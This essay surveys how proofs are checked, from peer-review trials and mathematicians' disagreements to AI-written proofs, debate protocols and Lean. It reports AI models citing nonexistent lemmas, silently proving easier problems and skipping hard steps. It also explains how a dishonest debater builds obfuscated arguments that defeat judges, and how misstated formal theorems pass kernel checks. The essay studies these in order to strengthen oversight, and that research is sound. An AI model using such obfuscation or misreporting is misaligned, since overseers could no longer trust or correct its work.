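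*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial at the *BMJ*, in which 607 reviewers were randomly assigned to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. All received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, likewise concluded from a later survey of such studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

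The averages hide large differences between reviewers and between errors. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so some reviewers found twice the average and others found almost nothing. Reviewers most often reported biased randomization, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

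A detection rate of 2.58 out of nine is about 29%. If three reviewers each had that chance of catching each error, independently of one another, together they would miss about three of the nine. The real number would be higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same obscure errors. This may not matter much for a paper with nine major errors, since finding one can be enough to reject it. It matters more for an argument with a single fatal error, which a reviewer would miss about 71% of the time at the average rate.

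These rates may not apply directly to proofs, because the planted errors concerned the design and reporting of medical studies, where a reader often has to notice that something is missing. The reports may also understate what reviewers noticed, since reviewers write them to advise an editor, and a reviewer who has found two fatal problems has little reason to list a third. On the other hand, the researchers did not place the errors where reviewers were least likely to look, whereas an optimizer would.

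### Mathematicians reading short proofs

Experts do better on short proofs with clear mistakes. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates to judge six proofs, with no time limit. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs that had clear mistakes, while the undergraduates did not.

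The mathematicians and students did not differ significantly in total reading time, but the mathematicians spent less of it looking at formulas (45%, compared with 55% for the students) and looked back and forth more between consecutive lines. Inglis and Alcock interpret this back-and-forth as an effort to work out the unstated reason why one line follows from another.

The mathematicians disagreed about the other three proofs. They split six to six on one that involved the exponential function. One objected that the proof left the function's definition unclear. Another thought the proof was probably valid but relied on many hidden assumptions. The eight mathematicians in an earlier experiment by Keith Weber, which Inglis and Alcock summarize, also disagreed about two of the same short proofs, with one person dissenting on one proof and two on the other.

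Some of the mathematicians may have missed a problem that others saw, or they may have noticed the same gap and disagreed about whether a proof can have it. A larger study gives some support to the second explanation. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about one purported proof in undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. They then showed those who had accepted it a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds, which is hard to explain if they had just overlooked the problem.

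Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The participants disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they considered unusual, but agreed much more about typical proofs. The proofs in all these studies were far shorter than research papers. The results show that experts can find a clear mistake on a single page, but someone checking a thousand steps must do this on every page and also decide which gaps to accept.

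Many readers do not try to find errors in a proof. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that 72% of 118 mathematicians surveyed agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it. When a proof was in a respected journal and by an author they trusted, 83% agreed that the author's authority often made them very confident in it. This trust depends on referees checking proofs. But when Weber and colleagues asked 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience whether a trusted author often made them very confident in a manuscript's proof, 39% agreed and 41% disagreed.

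These are self-reports. In an experiment, 190 mathematicians rated how persuasive an argument was from 0 to 100. Those who were told that it came from a textbook by the famous mathematician J. E. Littlewood rated it more than 17 points higher than those who did not know the author. That argument was informal, and the effect disappeared with deductive proofs, possibly because the proofs were simple. Trusting an author is often reasonable, since reliable authors make fewer mistakes. But if each reader relies on the others to check carefully, a hundred readers may provide much less checking than a hundred independent readers would, as happened with Voevodsky's lemma.

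### Errors in proofs written by AI

Language models now write proofs faster than experts can read them. In First Proof, a test published in 2026, mathematicians set ten questions from their unpublished research and graded the answers. The best publicly available models failed nearly all the questions, usually with long, confidently worded proofs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) classifies the failures using the mathematicians' comments.

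Some proofs cited lemmas that do not exist. Others solved an easier problem than the one in the question without mentioning the change. One task was to decide whether two probability measures were equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. The model falsely asserted that one of them was equivalent to a simpler measure, which was the point the question was testing. It called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and reasoned correctly from there to the wrong answer.

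The model made an error much like Kempe's when answering a geometry question. It showed correctly how to smooth a surface near each corner, but did not check that the adjustments were compatible where the regions overlapped. A reader who checks each adjustment separately will find nothing wrong, because the flaw is in how the adjustments fit together.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also generated eight proofs for three of the questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in First Proof. All eight were wrong, and each depended on an important claim that it did not justify. They could not confirm that any of the citations were invented, so checking references would not have exposed the main problem. They built an automatic audit that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "clearly", then asks a model whether the claim needs support. The audit found an unsupported claim in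 four proofs. The other four applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions did not hold, and no such phrase marked the error. Eight proofs are too few to estimate a general rate, and the model was already old by 2026, but the missed errors show that searching for suspicious wording is not enough.

Stronger models made related mistakes. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and checks proofs of open research problems, built after experiments with coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models often wrote out the easy parts at length and passed over the hardest step with a phrase such as "it is straightforward to verify". In ten single attempts at two probability problems, GPT-5.5 Pro left out essential steps every time. The system requires the model to mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full, and its verifier looks for difficult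 steps that the model has left unmarked. Because errors are unevenly distributed, a checker with limited time gains more by examining those steps than by choosing steps at random.

How often AI verifiers miss errors depends on the verifier and on the proofs. The weak model that Nie and colleagues tested accepted about two in five invalid research-level proofs. QED's final verifier did much better on a different kind of test. It accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts later agreed with all 17 decisions. But even if those 17 proofs were independent, the true error rate among accepted proofs could be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence. Many of them probably came from the same few research projects, which makes the evidence weaker. The test also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

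An and colleagues' earliest version, which used the same model to write and check proofs, performed worse. The model wrote and checked in separate calls so that the checker could not see the writer's working. The checker still often missed subtle flaws, and they attribute this to tendencies in reasoning that the writer and checker shared. They report more frequent false acceptances as a result but give no rate. Their explanation fits the arithmetic for two readers who miss the same errors. Kapranov and Voevodsky may have had the same difficulty when they convinced each other that the objection to their theorem did not apply.

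A shared model cannot be the whole explanation, because the prover and verifier also shared one in the later test of 214 proofs. An and colleagues had changed the verifier's task so that the verifier compared the claim with the original problem word by word, looked up each citation, and checked that the parts of the proof fitted together before examining the individual steps.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, offer a possible reason why checking a proof one step at a time helps. They tested models on proofs in simple formal languages, where a program can identify the first real error. Models often wrote proofs containing inferences that they rejected when shown the same inferences on their own. Asking a model about each step separately can therefore uncover some of its own errors that it missed while writing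 the longer argument. It will not uncover an error the model makes in every context, such as always misstating a particular theorem. To catch that, the verifier has to look the theorem up or use a model that makes different errors.

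## Obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither side can find

Simpson's counterexample gave mathematicians good reason to think that Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof was wrong, but for years nobody could point to the faulty step. They had not meant to mislead anyone, but a dishonest prover in a debate can create the same situation on purpose. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate, although both know it is there. This is a serious problem for debate, because the honest side is supposed to win by showing the judge the step that fails.

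### Debates about physics

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI studied debate by having people play the part of the AI systems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes how two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who did not, with one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight, and the air weighs almost nothing.) The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

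One reason was that dishonest debaters evaded questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or replying with questions of their own. The team therefore gave the debates a fixed structure. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one objection. After a few rounds, the judge had to rule on a single narrow point.

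Short claims left more room for ambiguity. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, more of it does end up under water, but the water need not spill. If the phrase includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which part the opponent attacked. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment of making the claim. The copy doesn't know which part is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. (People can't be copied, so one version for human debaters used a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.)

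Barnes and Christiano list several further repairs, including one that lets a debater give up a small part of the score to choose which claim the debate pursues. This repair depends on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is. Such a debater can give up points several times, reach the mistake, and win the points back, while a dishonest debater who gives up points to pursue a correct argument never finds a mistake and loses them.

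This failed in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes, a member of the team, played both sides. Barnes was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, and the rules at the time let an argument stand unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But the team did not want judges to weigh two large arguments against each other, since that seemed unlikely to work in subjects the judge does not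 understand.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They drew each argument as a tree with the wrong answer at the top. Each answer has subquestions below it, and the prover's answers to these should together imply the answer above. In one tree, the top answer is "It speeds up", and the prover supports it by answering yes to two subquestions. Those answers have their own subquestions, and the tree continues down to points that a judge can assess directly. The argument is flawed if some answer does not follow from those below it, or if one of the prover's answers is plainly worse than the honest alternative.

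An honest debater has to choose which branch of the argument to pursue at every level. In the trees for the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, nothing in the early branches showed which half contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without examining every node. One reader noticed that in the ball problem the honest debater had doubted every part equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

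### A false claim about factors

A number is composite if it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640 that if n is an odd prime, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, and Leonhard Euler later proved it. Dividing 2⁸⁶³² by 8,633 leaves a remainder of 7,020, so 8,633 is composite. The calculation takes only 18 multiplications with repeated squaring, keeping just the remainder each time. It doesn't involve testing possible divisors, and the result does not reveal one.

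If 8,633 is the product of two smaller numbers, at least one of them is no greater than its square root, which is about 92.9. A dishonest prover who wants to show that 8,633 is prime can therefore make four claims:

- No number from 2 to 23 divides 8,633.
- No number from 24 to 46 divides it.
- No number from 47 to 69 divides it.
- No number from 70 to 92 divides it.

If all four claims were true, 8,633 would be prime. The first three are true and the last is false, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. An opponent who has done Fermat's test knows that at least one claim is false but not which one. If the opponent happens to challenge the last claim, the prover can split it into claims about 70–81 and 82–92, and the opponent has to choose again. Once the debate reaches a single number, the judge can settle it with one division. But an opponent who picks one of the four ranges at random, and then a number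 at random within it, has only a 1 in 92 chance of reaching 89.

With a number this small, the opponent can try all 91 candidates. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same strategy for any such number. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of Fermat's, quickly shows that the number is composite. The prover still splits the possible divisors into intervals, claims that no interval contains a factor, and splits whichever interval the opponent challenges into smaller ones.

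Repeatedly halving the list of possible factors of RSA-2048 would take about a thousand rounds to leave one number. An opponent who guessed which half to keep would have roughly one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of choosing correctly every time. An opponent who could reliably pick the right half could factor RSA-2048 in those thousand rounds, and nobody has published an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. Both sides know that the prover has made a false claim, but neither can identify it.

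### One error among many claims

A prover can do this without any hard arithmetic, as Barnes and Christiano show with an example from formal logic. In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose F is the false conclusion that the prover has to defend, and A is a statement with an even chance of being true, such as "the coin under this cup shows heads". The prover makes two claims:

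1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together, the two claims imply F. If the coin shows heads, the second claim is false, and if it shows tails, the first is false. Exactly one is wrong, and identifying it requires knowing which side the coin shows.

The prover can defend each claim in the same way with another coin. To defend A, the prover picks a new statement B and claims that B implies A and that, if B implies A, then A is true. With a similar pair for the second claim, there are four claims at the bottom of the tree. Exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be false. Ten levels give 1,024 claims and twenty give more than a million, still with only one false.

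No judge would accept an argument about physics that depended on a coin under a cup, so for real questions Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing a subclaim that is related to the question, is probably true if the prover's answer is right, and is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that assuming it would help the prover's case. The prover then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure on each of those points. After many repetitions, the prover is either defending something true or has many relevant false claims to assume, which make a false answer easy to defend.

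The method works because each subclaim is plausible whether or not the conclusion is true. Knowing that the conclusion is false therefore tells an opponent very little about any particular subclaim. In the coin example, the opponent would give each claim a 50% chance of being false if there were two claims, and about a 0.1% chance if there were 1,024. The prover does not know where the error is either, so cross-examining the prover cannot reveal it.

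The same thing can happen with quantities. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who know how many numbers in a very long interval have some property and can count short stretches exactly, but usually have only estimates for lengths in between. Suppose the prover overstates the total by eight. The prover can assign half of the excess to each half of the interval and keep dividing, so that after three divisions there are eight stretches, each with a count that is too high by about one. The estimates are too rough to reveal an error that small. If it takes ten more divisions to reach stretches short enough to count, about eight of the 8,192 stretches have wrong counts, and an opponent who guesses at every division has about one chance in a thousand of ending at one of them.

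### What the judge sees

Suppose an honest prover defends a true conclusion with a long argument that fails if any step fails. A dishonest opponent can reply that the argument must contain a flaw that is too hard to find. An honest opponent facing an obfuscated argument has to say the same thing. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side says is probably sound and the other says is probably flawed. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is nearly every step of the obfuscated one.

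Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led its author to the answer, but an honest expert's argument may also differ from the expert's reasoning when it is simplified for a layperson. Length and dependence on many steps don't distinguish them either. The honest argument trees they drew for comparison already had 20 or 30 nodes with much of the argument still missing. In places, the debaters at the bottom of the tree disagreed only about whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely.

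A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on these points, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Even 99% confidence might not be enough, because small doubts about dozens of claims can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

Knowledge gained from experience causes the same problem even when nobody intends to deceive. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes imagined two debaters who disagree about whether a physics problem is easier to solve by considering energy or forces. One says that energy has worked better on past problems. That debater could claim that it worked better on both the first half of those problems and the second half, and invite the opponent to challenge either claim. But neither debater remembers the individual problems well enough to know which half to examine. An honest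 expert who relies on long practice may have no better way to support a true claim than the dishonest prover has to support the claim about factors.

### The limit for debaters with limited computing power

The original case for debate was much more hopeful. Irving and colleagues argued that a judge limited to efficient computation could use a perfectly played debate to answer any question in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. Cross-examination extended the result to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. This suggested that debaters could establish the conclusion of an argument too long for anyone to read by showing the judge a few small parts of it. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing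 power, who could factor RSA-2048 and find the false claim directly.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are themselves limited to efficient computation, one can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA. The initials stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited power but may be lying, and sends Arthur a single message, no longer than a fixed power of the question's length. Arthur checks it with an efficient procedure that may include random choices. A yes-or-no question is in MA if such a procedure exists with two properties:

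- If the answer is yes, there is a message that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- If the answer is no, Arthur accepts any message with probability at most 1/3.

These conditions are completeness and soundness for a one-message protocol. Arthur can make errors as rare as he likes by repeating the check with fresh random choices and taking the majority result. Every question in NP is also in MA, because Arthur can ignore the random choices and check the certificate.

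The limit arises because debate was supposed to save work by having the honest debater go directly to the flaw. If the debaters can find the flaw only by checking one step after another, someone must check enough steps that a flaw would probably have turned up. But anyone with enough computing power to do that could have the debaters write out their whole arguments and have a program trained to imitate a human judge look for mistakes. This combination of a written argument and an efficient checker is what MA allows. One reader proposed that each debater write a complete argument in advance, from which the opponent could quote unsupported passages. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

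A checker can still trust an argument short enough for them to find a single flaw, or a robust argument, in which a random sample of steps will probably include a wrong one if the conclusion is wrong. Debate is therefore still useful, since a robust argument may be far too long for a person to work through alone. Barnes and Christiano nevertheless believe that many important decisions cannot be settled by either kind of argument, because experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many more answers than they can support, in a reasonable time, with a 90% convincing argument that a layperson can check step by step.

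The MA limit is an analogy from complexity theory, offered without a proof that it applies to debates in ordinary language. It also assumes that debaters can't find flaws much faster than by searching through the steps. That is plausible for factoring. Whether it is true of physics, law or economics depends on how common obfuscated arguments are there and on whether a judge can recognise them.

### Whether a judge could recognise obfuscation

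Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would defeat debate in practice. The proof that a primality test works is fairly short, so a capable opponent should be able to find any error in it. An honest debater might convince the judge of this, and the opponent's failure to find an error would then count in favour of the proof. The same failure would count for very little with the claims about factors, since everyone expects factors to be hard to find. The judge could then refuse to accept arguments like the one about factors. Barnes and Christiano are concerned about subjects where the difference is less obvious, and they point to false proofs that mathematicians believed for years.

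There is limited evidence that such arguments are easy to make in other subjects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human debates, and infer that it is likely in some settings. Barnes was more cautious in the interview with Filan. The team had made up a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could produce more, but Barnes did not think others should necessarily be convinced by this. A reader asked whether anyone had shown the trees to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and was told that nobody had done so systematically. Three physics trees that their own writers found hard to search show that the problem is worth studying, but not how often it would arise.

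The same reader thought the honest debater should respond by debating whether the argument was obfuscated. But the debater may not be able to explain the suspicion to the judge. Someone who has solved many mechanics problems may feel that one approach is messy and another clean, without being able to give a reason that a layperson could check. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy for using forces where energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea which approaches were reasonable, which is usually the judge's position.

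A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the theory of debate, was more hopeful, observing that an obfuscated argument has to spread a small probability of error over many claims. This is easy with factors, but it may be difficult in other subjects, and people may be able to tell when it is. For example, a lie about the meaning of a foreign text might soon contradict something else in the text. If provers can build obfuscated arguments only in certain circumstances, a judge could learn to recognise those circumstances and trust long arguments elsewhere.

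The reply divided the problem according to how much extra work the opponent would need. Mild obfuscation is probably common. A prover asked for the best available plan may offer the best one found so far, knowing that a longer search might turn up a better one. In most such cases an opponent with more time or computing power can win, so one can test the answer by giving the other side the larger share and seeing whether the answer changes. This test does not work for a number like RSA-2048, because finding a factor takes enormously more effort than dividing up the range. A full answer to the worry would have to show that such a gap in effort occurs only where the problem has extra structure that an honest debater can exploit. Nobody had shown this in 2024, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described the problem as an active area of research.

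Later theory found that one recognisable feature of obfuscated arguments is how much their conclusions depend on single claims. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a prover who says that most of the correct papers in a field support some assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and the prover lists 66 as correct and supportive. If the majority is really on the other side, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. An opponent who examines one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If the prover lists only 50, one wrongly listed paper is enough to reverse the result, and the chance of finding it falls to 2%. Li and colleagues argue that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends so heavily on individual pieces of evidence and also on uncertain human judgement about each one.

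The commenter was therefore partly right. If one false claim is enough to invalidate an argument, the argument must depend on that claim, and a debater can point out this dependence without knowing where the error is. But many correct arguments, including most mathematical proofs, depend on their claims in the same way. Li and colleagues prove that if debaters can learn only how the human judge would answer individual questions, no protocol can find the flaw in an argument with this dependence using substantially fewer questions than well-chosen random sampling needs.

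Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol to avoid this problem, and they accept that it rejects all arguments of this fragile kind because it cannot tell the true ones from the false ones. A prover with a true conclusion has to find another argument that could survive a few mistakes, and for some true conclusions the prover may not be able to find one.

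## Checks that hold however strong the prover is

An opponent in a debate may be unable to find one false claim among a million. For some questions, the checker needs no opponent. It can use a procedure that exposes a false claim with a known probability whatever the prover does, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows the procedure in advance.

### A random test for matrix products

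A square matrix is a table of numbers with n rows and n columns. To find one entry of the product of two matrices A and B, one multiplies the numbers in a row of A by the numbers in a column of B, pair by pair, and adds the results. Doing this for every entry takes n³ multiplications. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A prover claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last entry should be 50.

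In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to catch such errors without redoing the multiplication. The checker flips a coin for each column to get a list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result. If C is right, multiplying C by r gives the same answer. For r = (1, 1), multiplying by B gives (11, 15), and multiplying that by A gives (41, 93). Multiplying r by C gives (41, 94), so the claim is false. For r = (1, 0), both routes give (19, 43), so the check misses the error. Of the four possible lists, the two with a 1 in second place catch it.

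A wrong product of any size passes one trial with probability at most one half. Suppose one entry of C is wrong and the coins for all the other columns have been flipped. The remaining coin determines whether the error in that entry counts towards the total for its row. Adding a nonzero error changes the total, so the two routes can agree in that row for at most one of the coin's two results. A wrong product therefore has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 independent trials.

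Casting out nines lacks this protection, because a prover who knows the test can write 1,801 instead of 1,081 and always pass. With Freivalds' test, no wrong answer is sure to pass, provided the prover hands over C before the checker flips the coins.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² operations, since each entry is used once. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the costs compare as follows:

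| Task | Growth rate | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One trial of Freivalds' test | n² | 100 million |
| Multiplication at the lowest possible rate | n^2.25 | 1 billion |
| Multiplication by Strassen's 1969 method | n^2.81 | about 170 billion |
| Multiplication entry by entry | n³ | 1 trillion |

Constant factors matter at this size. Twenty trials with three matrix–list multiplications each take about 6 billion steps, which is more than the 1 billion in the second row but far less than the trillion for entry-by-entry multiplication. The ratio between the first two rows grows as the fourth root of n, so it is 10 here and 100 when n is 100 million.

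Until November 2026, nobody knew whether this gap was real. Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, in which case multiplying would eventually take about as little computation as checking. The best known lower bounds were constant multiples of n² (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). In October, OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, which Shpilka (2026) wrote up for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method has a lower exponent. The proof shows that such a method could be used to repeatedly compress networks that test whether the items in a list are all different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

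In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Most claims that checking is easier than finding still depend on an unproved assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but this one does not. However, it applies only to methods that work by arithmetic on the matrices' entries, and a factor of n^0.25 is tiny compared with the exponential gaps that most theorists suspect for problems such as SAT.

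### Questioning a prover with unlimited power

The host with a hundred guests had no short proof that every guest list fails, but a conversation with a powerful prover can establish it. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol, in which a prover defends a claim about the value of a very long sum, such as the number of guest lists that work.

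Take only the host's first two conditions, that Ann or Ben must come and that Cara must come if Ann does. Let A, B and C be 1 for guests who come and 0 for guests who don't. The expression A + B − AB is 1 when the first condition holds and 0 when it fails, and 1 − A + AC does the same for the second. Their product,

p(A, B, C) = (A + B − AB)(1 − A + AC),

is 1 for each list that works and 0 for the others. Adding up its values over all eight lists gives the number that work, which is 4.

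Suppose the prover claims that the number is 5. In the first round, the host asks for the sum over Ben and Cara only, with A left as a variable. The true answer is 2 + A − A², which equals 2 at both A = 0 and A = 1. These values add up to 4, so the prover has to send a different quadratic whose two values add up to 5, such as 2 + 2A − A².

The host confirms that the values add up to 5, then draws a random whole number from 0 to 100 and substitutes it for A. If the number is 7, the prover's quadratic gives −33. The prover must now defend the claim that the sum of p(7, B, C) over Ben and Cara is −33. The true sum is −40, so this claim is also false, but it has one fewer variable. Two different quadratics agree at most at two points, so the chance that the host's number makes the new claim true is at most 2 in 101.

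The next two rounds replace B and C with random numbers in the same way. No sum is then left, so the host can evaluate p at the three numbers and check the prover's last value. Setting A to 7 works as a test, even though it has no meaning as an invitation, because changing a polynomial's values at 0 and 1 also changes its values almost everywhere else.

With a hundred guests, the check takes a hundred rounds. If no guest appears in more than 20 conditions and the host does the arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰, a false count passes them all with probability below 10⁻²⁶. The host does little work in each round, and if a count of zero passes, the host can conclude that no list works.

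IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient checker can settle by making random choices and exchanging messages with a single prover, under the same limits on error as in MA. Adi Shamir used these methods to prove that IP = PSPACE. The checker therefore needs only one untrusted prover for every question that Irving and colleagues' original argument covered with two debaters.

To answer in the first round, even an honest prover may have to add up values for 2⁹⁹ lists. The protocol would also expose a false claim that no number in some range divides RSA-2048, but proving a true claim of that kind through the protocol would take far more computing power than anyone has. Although soundness holds against provers of any strength, completeness requires a very strong prover, so Barnes and Christiano's problem remains for debaters with limited computing power.

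### Proofs that a reader can spot-check

An honest prover who already has a complete formal proof can do much better. Several groups proved the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") in the early 1990s. It shows that every question in NP has a checker that reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of a proof, however long the proof is. If the answer is yes, there is a proof in a special format that the checker always accepts, and its length is at most a fixed power of the question's length. If the answer is no, the checker rejects anything the prover writes with probability at least one half. Repeating the check 20 times reduces the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million.

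Spot checks of an ordinary proof usually miss a single wrong step. The special format avoids this by spreading every error across the whole text. For example, a simple code for three bits has one entry for each of their eight subsets, recording whether that subset contains an odd number of ones. Changing the third bit changes the four entries whose subsets include it. Any two different messages differ in half of their encoded entries, even if the messages themselves differ in only one bit.

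A dishonest prover could write a text that doesn't encode anything, so the checker must also test for this. The checker picks two subsets at random and looks up their entries and the entry for the bits in exactly one of them. In a real encoding, the first two entries determine the third. A text that nearly always passes this test must be close to a real encoding. The checker then combines the rules of the proof at random. If any rule is broken, the combination fails half the time, for the same reason that a wrong matrix product fails Freivalds' test. This simple code makes the text exponentially long, but the full theorem uses polynomials to keep it short.

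Prose has no such encoding. If the historian misdates a piece of pottery on page 12, page 30 does not change. A prover could encode the letters of the fifty pages, but the checker would have no rules to combine, because nobody has written down which sentences may follow from which. Someone must turn the argument into premises and rules before the checker can test it this way.

### Proof assistants

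Mathematicians can check their proofs with proof assistants such as Lean. Part of Lean fills in the details of a proof, and a small program called the kernel then checks every inference, so the check does not depend on how clever the prover is. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the trusted component that every proof has to pass.

AI systems wrote very long formal proofs in 2026. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and came to 13 million lines, whereas people needed about 20 working years to formalize the Kepler conjecture in about 500,000 lines. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and other mathematicians rushed to check it with a checker that Breitner had just created.

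A checker can be far behind a prover and still have good grounds to accept a theorem, as with the matrix multiplication result. On 30 November, Maier knew of no specialist's public assessment of the 111-page paper. Five days later, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported a rebuild of the formal proof from its 257,771 lines of code. Two separately written kernels accepted the proof. Aaronson expects that understanding such proofs could take years, but he treats those that come directly from OpenAI or Anthropic as correct unless there is evidence against them.

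The checker still needs a powerful enough computer. Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how an ordinary machine quickly ran out of memory when compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof did compile on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the intended one. For example, the Xena Project gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This looks right at first glance, but natural numbers in Lean include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

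That mistake would do little harm, because no proof of a false statement should pass. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. If the code requires p + q − N to equal 0, instead of requiring p + q to equal N, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every N from 6 upwards. Karazoupis used a truncated subtraction with the same effect, and six kernel checks accepted the proof. The pair gave the right sum for only one of 999,998 even targets, the number 6.

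The same thing happens when nobody intends to mislead. Problem 124 in an online collection of Paul Erdős's problems appeared in three of his papers, but he left out a key condition in two. In 2025 the AI system Aristotle solved the weaker version and formalized the solution in Lean within hours. Until then, nobody had noticed that the omission made the problem easy.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often such mismatches occurred when they ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 of Erdős's problems. Of 200 candidate solutions that people could definitely grade, 63 were mathematically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. The solutions were in prose, but Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have helped. In one case the collection had copied the question accurately, and the flaw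 was in Erdős's own paper. The rate of mismatches may be unusually high, because faulty questions tend to be easier and so attract more correct solutions.

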